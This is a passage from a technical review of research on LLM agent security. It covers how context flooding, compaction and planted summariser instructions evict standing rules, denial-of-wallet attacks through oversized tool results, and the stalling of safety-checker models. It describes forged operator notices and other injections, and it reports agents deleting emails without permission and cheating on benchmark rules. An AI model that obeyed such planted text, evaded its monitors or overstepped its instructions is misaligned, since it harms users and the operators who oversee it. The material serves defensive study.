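An attacker can try to cause truncation by sending large amounts of text, which researchers call context flooding or context stuffing. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, 2025) describes web pages that contain long, harmless padding followed by a planted instruction. If the system prompt, the user's request and the page together exceed the context window, some text must be dropped, and the attacker hopes it will be the safety instructions. In October 2025 Cohen reported that these attacks become effective once the page fills 60% to 70% of the window.

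This finding has little support. Cohen states it in one sentence and gives no success rates or number of trials. The test used a simplified agent built for the study, and the paper labels many of its other results as illustrative. The pages also contained a planted instruction, so some of the attacks might have worked without any padding.

Two months later, Liao (2025) reported an apparently opposite result in *Overcoming State Inertia*. Liao had trained a small model, Phi-3.5, to give recent turns more weight than old ones so that it would adapt when a user changed their mind. This could also weaken safety instructions at the start of the conversation, so the design includes a shield that exempts them. Liao tested it with three conversations, each containing about 3,200 tokens of text that claimed, among other things, that the rules no longer applied. The model gave no harmful help in any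 of them, with or without the shield.

But Phi-3.5 can read 128,000 tokens, so the flood filled only 2.5% of the window and displaced nothing. Two of the cases concerned explosives and biological weapons, which models are trained to refuse to help with, and Liao gives this as the reason the refusals survived without the shield. Models don't learn in training that a particular company forbids outside email, so that rule exists only in the agent's context. The two tests therefore don't contradict each other, and neither measured whether a flood makes an agent lose such a rule.

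### Policy-carriage integrity

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, defines the property that such a test should measure. (The protected fields described earlier are a later design by the same researcher.) A harness has policy-carriage integrity if every trusted rule that applies to the next action reaches the decision state, still forbids everything it originally forbade, and still refers to the same people, objects and conditions. This can fail in three ways:

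| Failure | What has happened | Example with the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction | The rule is missing | The harness dropped the morning's messages |
| Weakening | The rule now permits something it used to forbid | The summary says the employee prefers internal email where practical |
| Misbinding | The wording survives but refers to something else | "Don't send this draft outside" now appears to refer to a different draft |

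Santos-Grueiro counts a summary that makes a rule stricter as a loss of usefulness, not as weakening. In this scheme, eviction is a failure of availability and weakening is a failure of integrity. Misbinding has the least evidence.

The harness must decide which rules to include before it knows what the model will do. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires every rule that could apply to any action open to the agent. If $C$ is the set of those actions, the required rules are

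$$A^+ = \bigcup_{\alpha \in C} \mathrm{Applicable}(\alpha).$$

The rule about outside addresses belongs in every decision state as long as the assistant can send email, even when the employee has only asked for a summary.

Whether the rules fit depends on the space that is actually free, which is smaller than the advertised window:

$$B_{\text{effective}} = W - T_{\text{fixed}} - T_{\text{output}}$$

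Here $W$ is the size of the window, and $T_{\text{output}}$ is the space reserved for the model's answer. $T_{\text{fixed}}$ covers the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the current request. The rules and the rest of the history share what remains. The pressure on that space is

$$\rho = \frac{T_{\text{data}}}{B_{\text{data}}}$$

where $T_{\text{data}}$ is the length of all the messages, documents and tool results that could go in, and $B_{\text{data}}$ is the space left for them once the harness has set some aside for the rules. When $\rho$ is above 1, the harness has to cut something.

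Suppose the email assistant's window holds 128,000 tokens. The fixed parts take 20,000, the reserve for the answer takes 8,000 and the rules take 500, so $B_{\text{data}}$ is 99,500. The contract, the start of the supplier's thread and the rest of the day's work bring the history to 60,000 tokens, so $\rho$ is 0.60. The stranger then sends another 60,000 tokens, which raises $\rho$ to about 1.21, and the harness has to remove at least 20,500 tokens. If it cuts the oldest messages first and the morning's rule is one of them, the rule is among the first things removed, although it takes up almost no space. If the harness keeps the rule somewhere else, the assistant loses part of the thread or the contract instead.

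The same arithmetic might explain Cohen's threshold. A page that fills 70% of this window takes 89,600 tokens, so a little under 10,000 tokens of other history would bring the total to the limit.

### Where the harness keeps the rule

Santos-Grueiro applied these measures to recordings of real agent runs. The recordings contained 1,672 decision points from customer service tasks run with AutoGen, Microsoft's agent framework, and 324 from five programming tasks run with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. None came near overflow, and the highest $\rho$ was 0.113. Santos-Grueiro therefore calculated what each harness would have kept under higher pressure, with the rule stored either in a protected place, such as the system prompt, or in an early message. The table gives the share of decision points at which the rule remained intact.

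| How the harness shortens the history | Where the rule is | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 1$ | $\rho = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, token limit | System prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit | Early message | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, recent messages only | Early message | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| AutoGen, beginning and end | Early message | 43% | 15% | 1% |
| OpenHands, rolling window | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% |
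| OpenHands, rolling window | Early message | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summary | Early message | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Protected rules always survived. AutoGen lost most of the unprotected rules even at half the available space. One of its settings keeps only a fixed number of recent messages, regardless of length. The last row is less certain than the rest because the calculation used token counts rather than model-written summaries, so it appears to treat every summarised rule as weakened. The figures don't measure how often deployed agents come under this kind of pressure or how often their owners put rules in ordinary messages.

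Losing the rule didn't make agents misbehave in a follow-up test. Five models carried out 90 runs of workplace tasks with a forbidden tool always available and never proposed a forbidden action. They completed the task safely in 60 runs, produced unusable output in 21 and refused unnecessarily in 9. However, the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 runs, and zero violations in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%. The tool descriptions also still contained hints of the rule in every run.

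### Governance Decay

Chen published a much more alarming result in June 2026. Each test session began with a standing rule, continued with routine work until the harness compacted the history, and ended with a request that the agent would naturally fulfil by breaking the rule. The request included all the details the agent needed to fulfil it with one tool call. Ordinary software then checked whether that call broke the rule, for example by including a recipient outside the company.

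Five of the nine rules were organisational. They restricted outside email, purchases above $100, the region for database changes, the language of emails and the channel for status reports. The other four were safety norms, such as not deleting a production database and not disclosing a customer's social security number. Chen tested each rule three times on each of seven models under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 sessions.

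No model broke a rule while the full text of the rule was still in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions. The table gives the share of sessions with a violation, and each figure for a single model comes from 27 sessions. The last two columns show results from deliberate attacks.

| Model | Never given the rule | Ordinary compaction | Flood of text | Text aimed at the summariser |
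|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% | 48% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% | 44% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% | 26% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% | 19% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 7% | 22% |
| All seven | 47% | 30% | 26% | 28% |

Chen points out that DeepSeek broke rules in 16 of 27 sessions after compaction, compared with 10 of 27 when it had never received them, and suggests that a summary can make the forbidden task look normal. This is possible, but the difference could easily be chance.

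Violations depended on whether the rule survived the summary. For five of the models, another language model read 405 compacted histories and judged whether the rule was still there. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 sessions where it had disappeared and in none of the 90 where it had survived. A keyword search across all seven models gave a similar split, with violations in 43% of sessions where the rule was missing and 1% where it remained. The 38% and 43% rates are close to the 47% for agents that never had a rule, so an agent that loses a rule seems to behave much like one that was never given it.

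Chen also tested the effect of deletion separately from that of length. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it read the whole history of 5,900 tokens. When it read a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. The rate returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. This is strong evidence that deletion is enough to cause the failure. However, a 5,900-token history is too short to show how much weakened attention would add to the failure rate in a 100,000-token history.

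Compaction raised violations of organisational rules the most, by an average of 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for safety norms. Models tend to refuse to delete a production database even when no one has told them not to, but they don't tend to refuse ordinary email tasks. The overall figure of 30% therefore depends on the mix of rules tested, and would have been about 50% with only organisational rules.

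### Which model writes the summary

The agent's own model often writes the summary. Chen tried other combinations of three models on the organisational rules, running 15 sessions for each pair. The table again gives the share of sessions with a violation.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |
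| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |

GLM had looked safe because its own summaries keep the rule. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in about half of the sessions. Chen concludes that the failure depends on the summariser, not the agent, but the top row only partly supports this. When the same model wrote the summaries, the violation rate still ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted on them.

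Shorter summaries lost more rules. When Chen reduced the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. The problem also occurred outside the test harness, in widely available frameworks for building agents. In 20 sessions each with DeepSeek, violations reached 65% with LangGraph, 95% with LangMem and 100% with AutoGen.

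### Deliberate eviction

An external attacker can try to remove a standing rule by supplying so much text that the summary has no room for the rule, or by including an instruction to the summarising model to leave it out. The summarising model reads the whole history, so a prompt injection can reach it as easily as it reaches the agent.

Overall, neither method did more harm than ordinary compaction. They had the largest effect on models whose summaries usually keep the rule. GLM's violation rate rose from zero to 22% when the text addressed its summariser, and Gemini's rose from 4% to 19% under flooding. Chen then tried several wordings on three models and kept the most effective one for each. Violations of organisational rules reached 100% for DeepSeek, 85% for GLM and 65% for Claude, compared with 85%, 40% and 40% for a long document that contained no instruction to the summariser. This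 test covered only three of the seven models, although Chen describes it as defeating every model.

Removing the rule also doesn't get the attacker anything by itself, because somebody still has to ask for the forbidden action. Every test included that request, but a stranger who can only send email would have to plant it too, or wait for the employee to make it.

### Why the two papers disagree about behaviour

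Let $d$ be the probability that the rule is missing from the decision state. The overall violation rate is then

$$v = d\,v_{\text{lost}} + (1 - d)\,v_{\text{kept}}$$

where $v_{\text{lost}}$ and $v_{\text{kept}}$ are the rates without and with the rule. In the 405 sessions above, $d$ was 0.78, $v_{\text{lost}}$ was 0.38 and $v_{\text{kept}}$ was zero, which gives 30%. Santos-Grueiro mainly measured $d$, and agrees with Chen that it can be high. They disagree about $v_{\text{lost}}$, which was zero in the 20 relevant runs of one study and 38% in the other.

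The most obvious difference is the final request. Chen's requests call for the forbidden action, such as emailing the contract to an outside lawyer, so the rule is the agent's only reason to refuse. Santos-Grueiro's requests are neutral, such as finishing the maintenance and reporting the result, and the agent can usually comply without doing anything forbidden. A supplementary test in *Ghost in the Context* supports this explanation. When the rule was missing, agents broke it in 5 of 48 runs after a neutral request and in 11 of 48 after a conflicting one. They broke it in none of the 96 runs where it was visible.

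The kind of rule probably matters too. The supplementary test involved disclosing documents and switching off access controls in a cloud service, and many models would hesitate to do either even without a rule against it. Chen also found little effect for rules of this kind.

But a neutral request isn't always safe. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting the contents of an inbox despite an instruction to confirm before acting. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They asked it to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the user then sent a short message such as "continue".

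In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. The rule survived in only 25 of the summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was lost (37%, very close to Chen's figure) and in 2 of the 25 where it remained.

Here the summary led the agent towards the forbidden action. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email and spam, so the user only had to say "continue" for the agent to start deleting. (Separately, an agent may mistake the summary for a request from the user.) When the user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Restoring a rule may therefore not be enough if the rest of the summary describes a task that conflicts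 with it.

### How many rules survive in practice

To measure $d$ more broadly, Wang and colleagues inserted one of 15 user instructions at the start of histories of about 100,000 tokens. They used 50 histories in each of three settings: chat, tool use and research. Another model judged whether the compacted text still contained the instruction. On average, the compaction methods kept it 17% of the time. Methods that keep only the last few turns, or delete words without writing a summary, almost never kept it. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer histories, kept it most often, but its rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting.

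The average is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use. Each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as old and irrelevant. The researchers also tested 126 instructions from real bug reports for coding agents, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

Retention was higher when the history was short, reaching about 90% for some methods in the tool-use setting at 10,000 tokens. Instructions nearer the end usually survived better, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their being closer to the request for a summary. Marking an instruction as important raised one summariser's retention from 24% to 38%. Repeating it also helped, up to about 30 repetitions, which is more than most users would tolerate.

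Salle and colleagues found much better retention in real coding sessions. They examined 44 sessions in which people worked with an agent and extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries dropped only 6% of the instructions about which features to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

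Their explanation is that an agent can recover some information from elsewhere. If a summary omits a feature, the agent may find traces of it in the files it has written. A rule such as "don't touch the payment code" leaves no trace in the files, because obeying it means leaving that code unchanged. Saving the full history to disk doesn't solve this by itself, since an agent that has lost a rule has no particular reason to look for it.

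Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal when summarising removes standing rules. Salle and colleagues ran agents on ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild an existing program from scratch without copying it, using the internet or wrapping the original. The first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of these three rules, although the harness had explicitly asked for lasting constraints. By the tenth compaction, the average was 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.51 dropped rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 2.73, but even GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same however often it compacted.

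If each compaction lost rules independently at the initial rate, a rule's chance of surviving ten of them would be

$$\left(1 - \frac{0.92}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 2.6\%.$$

The observed share was about 36%. This is most likely because some models keep rules consistently and others lose them immediately, so the result of the first compaction is a good predictor of later results.

Agents broke the rules on ProgramBench, but they started before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why they began. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating might instead cause the rule to be lost, because an agent that is already cheating has little incentive to copy the rule into its summary.

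### Keeping the rules in the window

The simplest defence is to keep the rule in a part of the context that the harness never shortens. Chen also tested this and found that compaction caused no violations when the rule was in the system prompt, but raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was in memory and 33 when it was in a tool result. A company can put its permanent rules in the system prompt, but something has to recognise the employee's instruction from this morning as a rule and move it there.

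Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each message from the user and copy any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the harness attaches to every summary. In their three settings, the list contained 90% to 95% of the instructions. They then asked agents to choose between an answer that followed the instruction and one that didn't. Agents chose correctly about 54% of the time with the ordinary summary, not much better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list. Because the small model reads only the user's messages, a web page can't add a rule to the list, but the model will also miss a genuine rule in a policy document that the agent has opened.

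Chen's version, constraint pinning, stores the exact wording of each rule and reinserts it after every compaction. The harness also checks that the new context contains the rule. With pinning, no model broke a rule in the main test, even under the two attacks. A pinned rule took about 47 tokens, which makes Cohen's proposal to reserve about 30% of the window for instructions look excessive. Pinning didn't make agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was in an ordinary, uncompacted history.

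By contrast, a Spotlighting-style prompt left violations at 43%, because marking outside text can't restore a deleted rule. The perfect score for pinning assumes that the harness already has the rule's exact wording, so in practice pinning can only work as well as the step that finds the rules.

An agent with many rules may not have room for all of them. Santos-Grueiro studied this with 48 calculated cases, many of which had more rules than space. A harness that replayed as many of the applicable rules as would fit called the model with an incomplete set in 25 cases, with no sign that any were missing. Extra space reduced the number only to 20. The solution was to check before each call whether the complete set fit. With this check, the harness refused to proceed in those 25 cases and never ran with missing rules. After stopping, it could ask for a larger budget, split the task or hand the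 decision to a person.

Such a refusal makes a hidden failure visible, which is usually better before an irreversible action. It could also give attackers a new way to stop the agent if a flood of text could trigger it. Santos-Grueiro avoids this by giving the rules a separate budget that outside text can't use. A stranger's long thread can then displace other data but not the rules, though it can still cost the company money. Santos-Grueiro also designed a more elaborate system that records where each rule came from, but reports that it showed no measured advantage over replaying the applicable rules and checking that they fit.

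A forged notice can override pinned rules, however much space is available. Chen forged a notice from the operator that claimed to replace the pinned rules, and placed it in the recent part of the conversation. Agents then broke the rule in 17% of 60 sessions. Adding a statement that nothing in the conversation could override the rule lowered this to 10%, a difference of about four sessions, which could be due to chance. When a similar notice arrived in a tool result and was then summarised, agents broke the rule in only 2% of sessions.

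As with any prompt injection, the model has to determine which text in its context window has authority. Chen concludes that rule changes must reach the harness through a channel that conversation text can't imitate, such as a settings page only the operator can open.

An authorizer outside the model would also help with some rules. It can refuse every email to an outside address even if the rule is no longer in the model's context window or the model treats it as cancelled. It can hold back a deletion until the user clicks a real button. But it can enforce only rules that software can test, and "leave the payment code alone unless it's clearly broken" isn't one of them. A rule like that works only if it is in the window when the model chooses an action and the model follows it.

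## Oversized tool results that exhaust an agent's budget, 2026

A long thread from a stranger can stop the email assistant by using up its budget, even if all its standing rules remain intact. The provider charges for the whole history each time the harness resends it, so a tool result that stays in the context window adds to the bill at every later call until the task ends or the money, time or token allowance runs out. Security researchers call a deliberate attempt to exhaust a budget this way a denial-of-wallet attack.

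### How the bill grows

Suppose the starting prompt has $P$ tokens, each tool result adds $T$, and the harness never shortens the history. The first call reads $P$ tokens, the second reads $P + T$, and call number $i$ reads $P + (i-1)T$. The total input over $N$ calls is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(P + (i-1)T\bigr) = NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T.$$

An agent that makes 20 calls with a 5,000-token prompt and 2,000-token results processes 480,000 tokens in total. With 20,000-token results, the total is 3.9 million. If the agent then makes 40 calls instead of 20, the total roughly quadruples to 15.8 million. An attacker can therefore increase the total by making results longer or by persuading the agent to make more calls.

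The context window limits the tokens in each call but not the total across calls. In the 3.9-million-token example, the last call reads 385,000 tokens. A harness with a 128,000-token window would have compacted the history well before then, and 20 calls could use at most 2.56 million tokens. With a million-token window, the harness would not have needed to compact the history.

Agents also overspend without an attacker. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from public bug reports on 21 agent frameworks between 2023 and 2026. Khan searched for reports of overspending, so the collection shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is. One cause is repeated errors. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a failed tool call can make the harness add the history and system prompt to the input again, so repeated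 failures quickly fill the context window.

### A ratio of 14,293 and a bill of $3.40

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls what an outside service returns. The agent's owner has already connected the service, and the attacker can't change the user's request or the harness. In a typical attack, the service returns a padded page of search results with a notice that more results follow on the next page. This attacker is somewhat stronger than one who sends a single email, because they can adapt each reply to the agent's last request.

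Zhang and colleagues showed this accumulation in a small test that added 400 tokens of padding to results from a three-page document search. When only the first result was padded, each of the next three calls contained about 400 extra tokens. When every result was padded, the extra input rose from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The extra tokens disappeared when the harness removed the padding, and the agent still finished the task. The test had only eight sessions, two with unusable token counts, but the pattern matches the formula.

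The main experiment had 243 sessions, with and without attacks, on six model families, including GPT-4o, Mistral-Large and Llama 3.3. For each session, Zhang and colleagues divided the total input by the input of the first call. The highest ratio was 14,293, on Mistral-Large. The simplest attack had a median ratio of 4,337 on that model but 107 on GPT-4o-mini, mainly because some agents kept going much longer than others.

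The results look far less dramatic in dollars. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40 at list prices, about 136 times the $0.025 cost of the most expensive harmless session.

The ratio is so large partly because the total is divided by the size of the first call. In the example with 20,000-token results, the ratio is 780. If the starting prompt had 100 tokens instead of 5,000, the total would fall slightly, to 3.8 million tokens, but the ratio would rise to about 38,000. Harmless sessions also have ratios well above 1, because any agent that makes several calls resends its history. The median ratio for harmless sessions was as high as 55 on one model.

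The dollar comparison has weaknesses too. Only 78 sessions had a list price, only nine of those were harmless, and the harmless sessions used a different task from the attacked ones. Still, dollars are more useful for judging the damage. One user might not notice a loss of $3.40, but a company that ran 1,000 attacked sessions a day at an average of $0.82 each would lose $820 a day. A shared token allowance could also run out well before anyone looked at the bill.

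### Keeping, deleting or compressing old results

Deleting old tool results would stop the repeated charges, but the agent may still need those results. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on 12 tasks in which each step returned a record needed for the final answer, such as a number to add to a sum. They ran the tasks with two providers, Groq and Mistral.

An agent that kept every tool result completed at least 10 of the 12 tasks with each provider. Deleting old results reduced this to 2. An agent that compressed each old result into a short list of its facts completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. In a second version of the tasks, the results repeated the facts needed so far, and keeping every result cost 21% to 36% more than either deleting or compressing old ones.

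Ordinary code compressed the records without calling a model, so there was no summarising model that planted text could manipulate. This was possible because the records had a known format. Code that picks the important sentences out of a supplier's thread would be much harder to write, and a model-written summary can omit those sentences.

### Making the agent write more

An attacker can also inflate the model's output, which often costs more per token than input. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, modified tool servers so that a single request became a long series of calls. The tool requires a long filler argument in each call and returns the real result only on the last one. The user still gets the right answer, so a test that checks only the answer does not detect the attack.

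Across six models and two sets of tasks, the attack multiplied output by between 66 and 658 times. The highest ratio was on Mistral-Large, where output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, though this was also the fewest tokens the attack produced in any of the 12 combinations. The attack produced the most tokens, 90,298, on a model that normally used 950, a ratio of 95.

The attack also took up so much of the graphics processors' memory that other users' work on the same machines ran at about half its usual speed. Safety monitors flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, probably because the filler looked like a required part of using the tool. Limits on tokens and tool calls reduced how much the attack consumed, but it often still used much of what they allowed. Zhou and colleagues ran these experiments in a simulator, on tasks that needed only one tool.

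A similar attack had a smaller effect in a real OpenClaw installation with real billing. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the series of calls in a malicious skill and measured a median increase in total input of between 2.7 and 16.4 times, depending on the attack's settings and the model. Some agents wrote a short program to generate the filler instead of writing it out. OpenClaw also sends a long system prompt with every normal request, which raises the baseline and lowers the ratio.

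A tool can waste money without returning anything false. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by a paying customer of an online business service, who supplies both the request and a tool that reports whether an update has finished. The request tells the agent to confirm completion before it stops. If other users keep making changes, the tool truthfully reports that updates are pending, and the agent keeps checking. In one task the number of calls rose from 5 to 200, the most the test allowed. The service provider bears the cost. A provider that inspects only the tool will find nothing wrong, because the waste comes from how often the agent calls it.

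### Stalling the safety checker

Some developers have a second language model check each action before the agent carries it out. The checker reads the task, the history and the proposed action, writes an analysis, and decides whether to allow the action. It reads the same untrusted content as the agent, and the agent has to wait for its answer.

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that plants text imitating the form of a safety analysis. The paper is by a different group from *Beyond Max Tokens*. A safety checker treats the planted text as part of its task and works through it at length. Six older attacks, such as hiding a hard puzzle in the content, lengthened the checker's analysis by at most 20%, since a puzzle has nothing to do with judging safety. The new text made eight models write 13 to 63 times as much as usual. In a test with several agents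 working together, a single check took more than 12 minutes.

Most developers would respond with a time limit, but then the software needs a rule for what to do when time runs out. Zhou and colleagues tested both possible rules on ten online shopping tasks, with a 30-second limit:

- Allow the action: the agent completed 6 tasks. In one, it filled in payment details and placed an order while 10 checks timed out, so nobody reviewed the payment.
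- Block the action: the software refused 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed 3 tasks.

Without an attack, the agent completed 5 of the ten tasks. Ten tasks are too few to draw much from these totals, but the individual actions are informative. The user had asked for the purchase, so the unreviewed payment did no harm, but the same rule would also have allowed a payment prompted by planted text. In the multi-agent test, a checker that ran out of tokens passed malicious content that it normally blocked.

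If the checker stalls, allowing actions by default lets an attacker turn a delay into a failure of integrity, whereas blocking them leaves the user without a working agent. Zhou and colleagues argue that the attacker wins either way. That is true if one rule covers all actions, but a developer can choose a rule for each tool. During a stall, the agent could still open another page, while payments and outside emails wait for a person's approval. The attacker could still delay purchases, but could not get one through unreviewed. An authorizer made of ordinary software is also harder to stall, because it compares a tool call with a list of permissions instead of writing an analysis.

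When several agents share a checker, one poisoned document can delay all of them. In the test, harmless agents waited 113 to 146 seconds for the checker to finish with the attacked agent.

### Four limits in the harness

The harness is the natural place to control an agent's budget, because it has the whole history and controls whether the model is called again. Zhang and colleagues built four limits into the harness, each with a strict, moderate and relaxed setting. The harness checks these limits before it sends a tool result back to the model. A year earlier, the survey of 41 defences had found none for availability.

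| What the harness limits | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
| Size of the input | 20,000 tokens per turn, 50,000 per session |
| Growth since the last call | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first input if growth exceeds 2,000 tokens |
| Tool calls | 5 turns in a row, 3 calls per turn, 15 in total |
| Money spent | $0.10 |

The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks in the test at every setting, nearly always because the input grew too fast. Recorded attacks can't adapt to the limits, so Zhang and colleagues also designed seven attacks around the moderate thresholds, including one that added 9,999 tokens per call. The limits together stopped all seven, the most expensive after it had cost $0.105.

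The limits also stopped legitimate work. The growth limit raised only 2 false alarms in 1,050 harmless sessions, but the limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues removed those interruptions by applying that limit only when the history was also growing, but the $0.10 limit still stopped 7 of the tasks. The input limit could also interrupt legitimate work, since an agent with a 5,000-token prompt and ordinary 2,000-token results would exceed 20,000 tokens at its ninth call.

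One answer is for the harness to release more money as it verifies the agent's progress. In a test of 24 long tasks, agents completed 13 with a fixed budget of $0.10, which stopped nine others after nine of their ten steps. Agents completed 22 with a budget that could grow to $0.16, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra money may explain the difference.

Few published tools include such limits. Zhang and colleagues examined the full code of 95 randomly chosen projects that connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for doing so. Of these, 17 had at least one of the four kinds of limit, one had a limit on cost, and none had all four. However, the projects are mostly tool servers, and the maintainers of MCP's Python software replied that the application running the agent is responsible for controlling what goes back into the context.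 The audit therefore provides little evidence about how many harnesses limit spending.

### Bounded Autonomy

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, divide a task's budget among its subtasks. A trusted program, the host, controls the money, and the agent can't change the plan or the accounts:

1. Before the task starts, the host loads a fixed plan of subtasks and sets a total token limit. It puts 10% of the total in a recovery pool.
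2. When a subtask becomes ready, the host gives it a budget once, based on what similar harmless tasks needed. Retrying or renaming the subtask doesn't earn another.
3. Every model and tool call goes through a central gateway. Before a model call, the gateway reserves enough tokens for the whole input and the longest permitted answer. Afterwards it charges the actual use and returns the rest.
4. The host checks the result in the company's own records, such as an order database, before it opens the next subtask. It passes on a short list of facts instead of the full history.
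5. If a subtask runs out of money or gets stuck, the host can resume it with tokens from the recovery pool. All the subtasks share this pool and a maximum of three attempts, and nothing refills it.

The fourth step also slows the growth in token use. If each of four five-call subtasks starts with a fresh history, the multiplier of $T$ in the earlier example falls from 190 to 40. With 20,000-token results, the total falls from 3.9 million tokens to 900,000, plus the tokens in the short lists.

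The gateway's accounts always satisfy

$$H = S + F + A_{\text{subtasks}} + A_{\text{unassigned}} + A_{\text{recovery}}$$

where $H$ is the total limit, $S$ is what the agent has spent, $F$ is what the gateway has reserved for calls in progress, and the $A$ terms are unspent tokens. Calls only move tokens from one term to another. As long as no call uses more than its reservation, spending can't exceed $H$, whatever the planted text makes the model do.

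Chen and colleagues tested the design on simulated customer service tasks and compared it with an agent with the same plan but no budgets. Without attacks, both agents completed 76% of the tasks on a Qwen model and used almost the same number of tokens. The table gives the Qwen results at the highest intensity of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without budgets | Tokens with budgets | Success without | Success with |
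|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 512 KiB tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Not stated | 3 points lower |
| Up to four 128 KiB messages added to the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

The budgets helped most against the single huge result. The second attack may not have shown repeated billing, as it was meant to. It added only about 95,000 tokens to the undefended agent's usual total, less than the roughly 131,000 tokens the model would use to read four of its messages once each. Many of the tasks probably ended before all the messages arrived or before repeated charges could build up.

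The guarantee holds only if nobody tampers with the host or bypasses the gateway, the provider respects the maximum answer length, and the company's records show whether each subtask is complete. Comparing a contract with an email thread leaves no such record, unlike issuing a refund, so it's unclear how the host would verify the email assistant's main task.

The assumption about answer length can fail even when everyone is honest. Khan found that providers of some reasoning models bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the maximum doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues' gateway ends the run if a call exceeds its reservation, but the company already owes the money by then.

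### Using the limit to stop the task

A hard limit protects the budget by stopping the agent, which may be what the attacker wants. Let $L$ be the tokens a task really needs, $X$ the tokens the attacker adds and $B$ the budget. The task can finish only if

$$L + X \le B,$$

and the company can lose at most $B$. A larger budget is harder to exhaust but lets the attacker waste more, and a smaller one has the opposite effect.

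In Chen and colleagues' tests, the budgets limited the agent's consumption with or without the recovery pool, but without the pool an attacker could stop most tasks. Averaged over all attack intensities, the agent without the pool completed 21% of tasks when the attack added messages, 23% when it enlarged a tool result and 31% when it returned false errors. With the pool, these rates rose to 58%, 64% and 55%.

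The recovery pool is also a budget, and it does not refill. This prevents an attacker from using resources without limit by causing repeated interruptions. However, an attacker who causes three interruptions early in a task leaves nothing for an ordinary fault later. Chen and colleagues did not test an attacker who tried to do this.

A harness can also reduce $X$ by limiting how much of each tool result enters the history. Cutting every result to 2,000 tokens would reduce the earlier total from 3.9 million to 480,000, but it could also remove a changed price that a genuine supplier mentions at the end of a long thread. The dual-model pattern avoids some of this loss, because the quarantined model can read the whole thread in a separate call and return only a short list of differences. The company then pays for the thread once instead of at every later call.

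## Summaries mistaken for the user's own words, November 2026

Compaction can delete standing rules, but an authorizer outside the model, such as Progent, can still block tool calls that the user's request doesn't need. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that compaction can undermine this defence too, because many harnesses put the summary where the authorizer looks for the user's request.

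### How a refused transfer becomes a permitted one

In the main example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. One of the transactions the agent reads contains a planted instruction to pay the attacker. The agent attempts the transfer, but Progent blocks it because answering a question about spending doesn't require a payment.

The harness later compacts the session and inserts the summary into the conversation as a user message. The summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. At the next request, Progent derives a new policy from the latest user message, which now contains the summary. The new policy permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

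A summary mixes the user's words with text from documents and tools, and the authorizer attributes all of it to the user. This is an attribution mistake, not a malfunction in the summariser or Progent.

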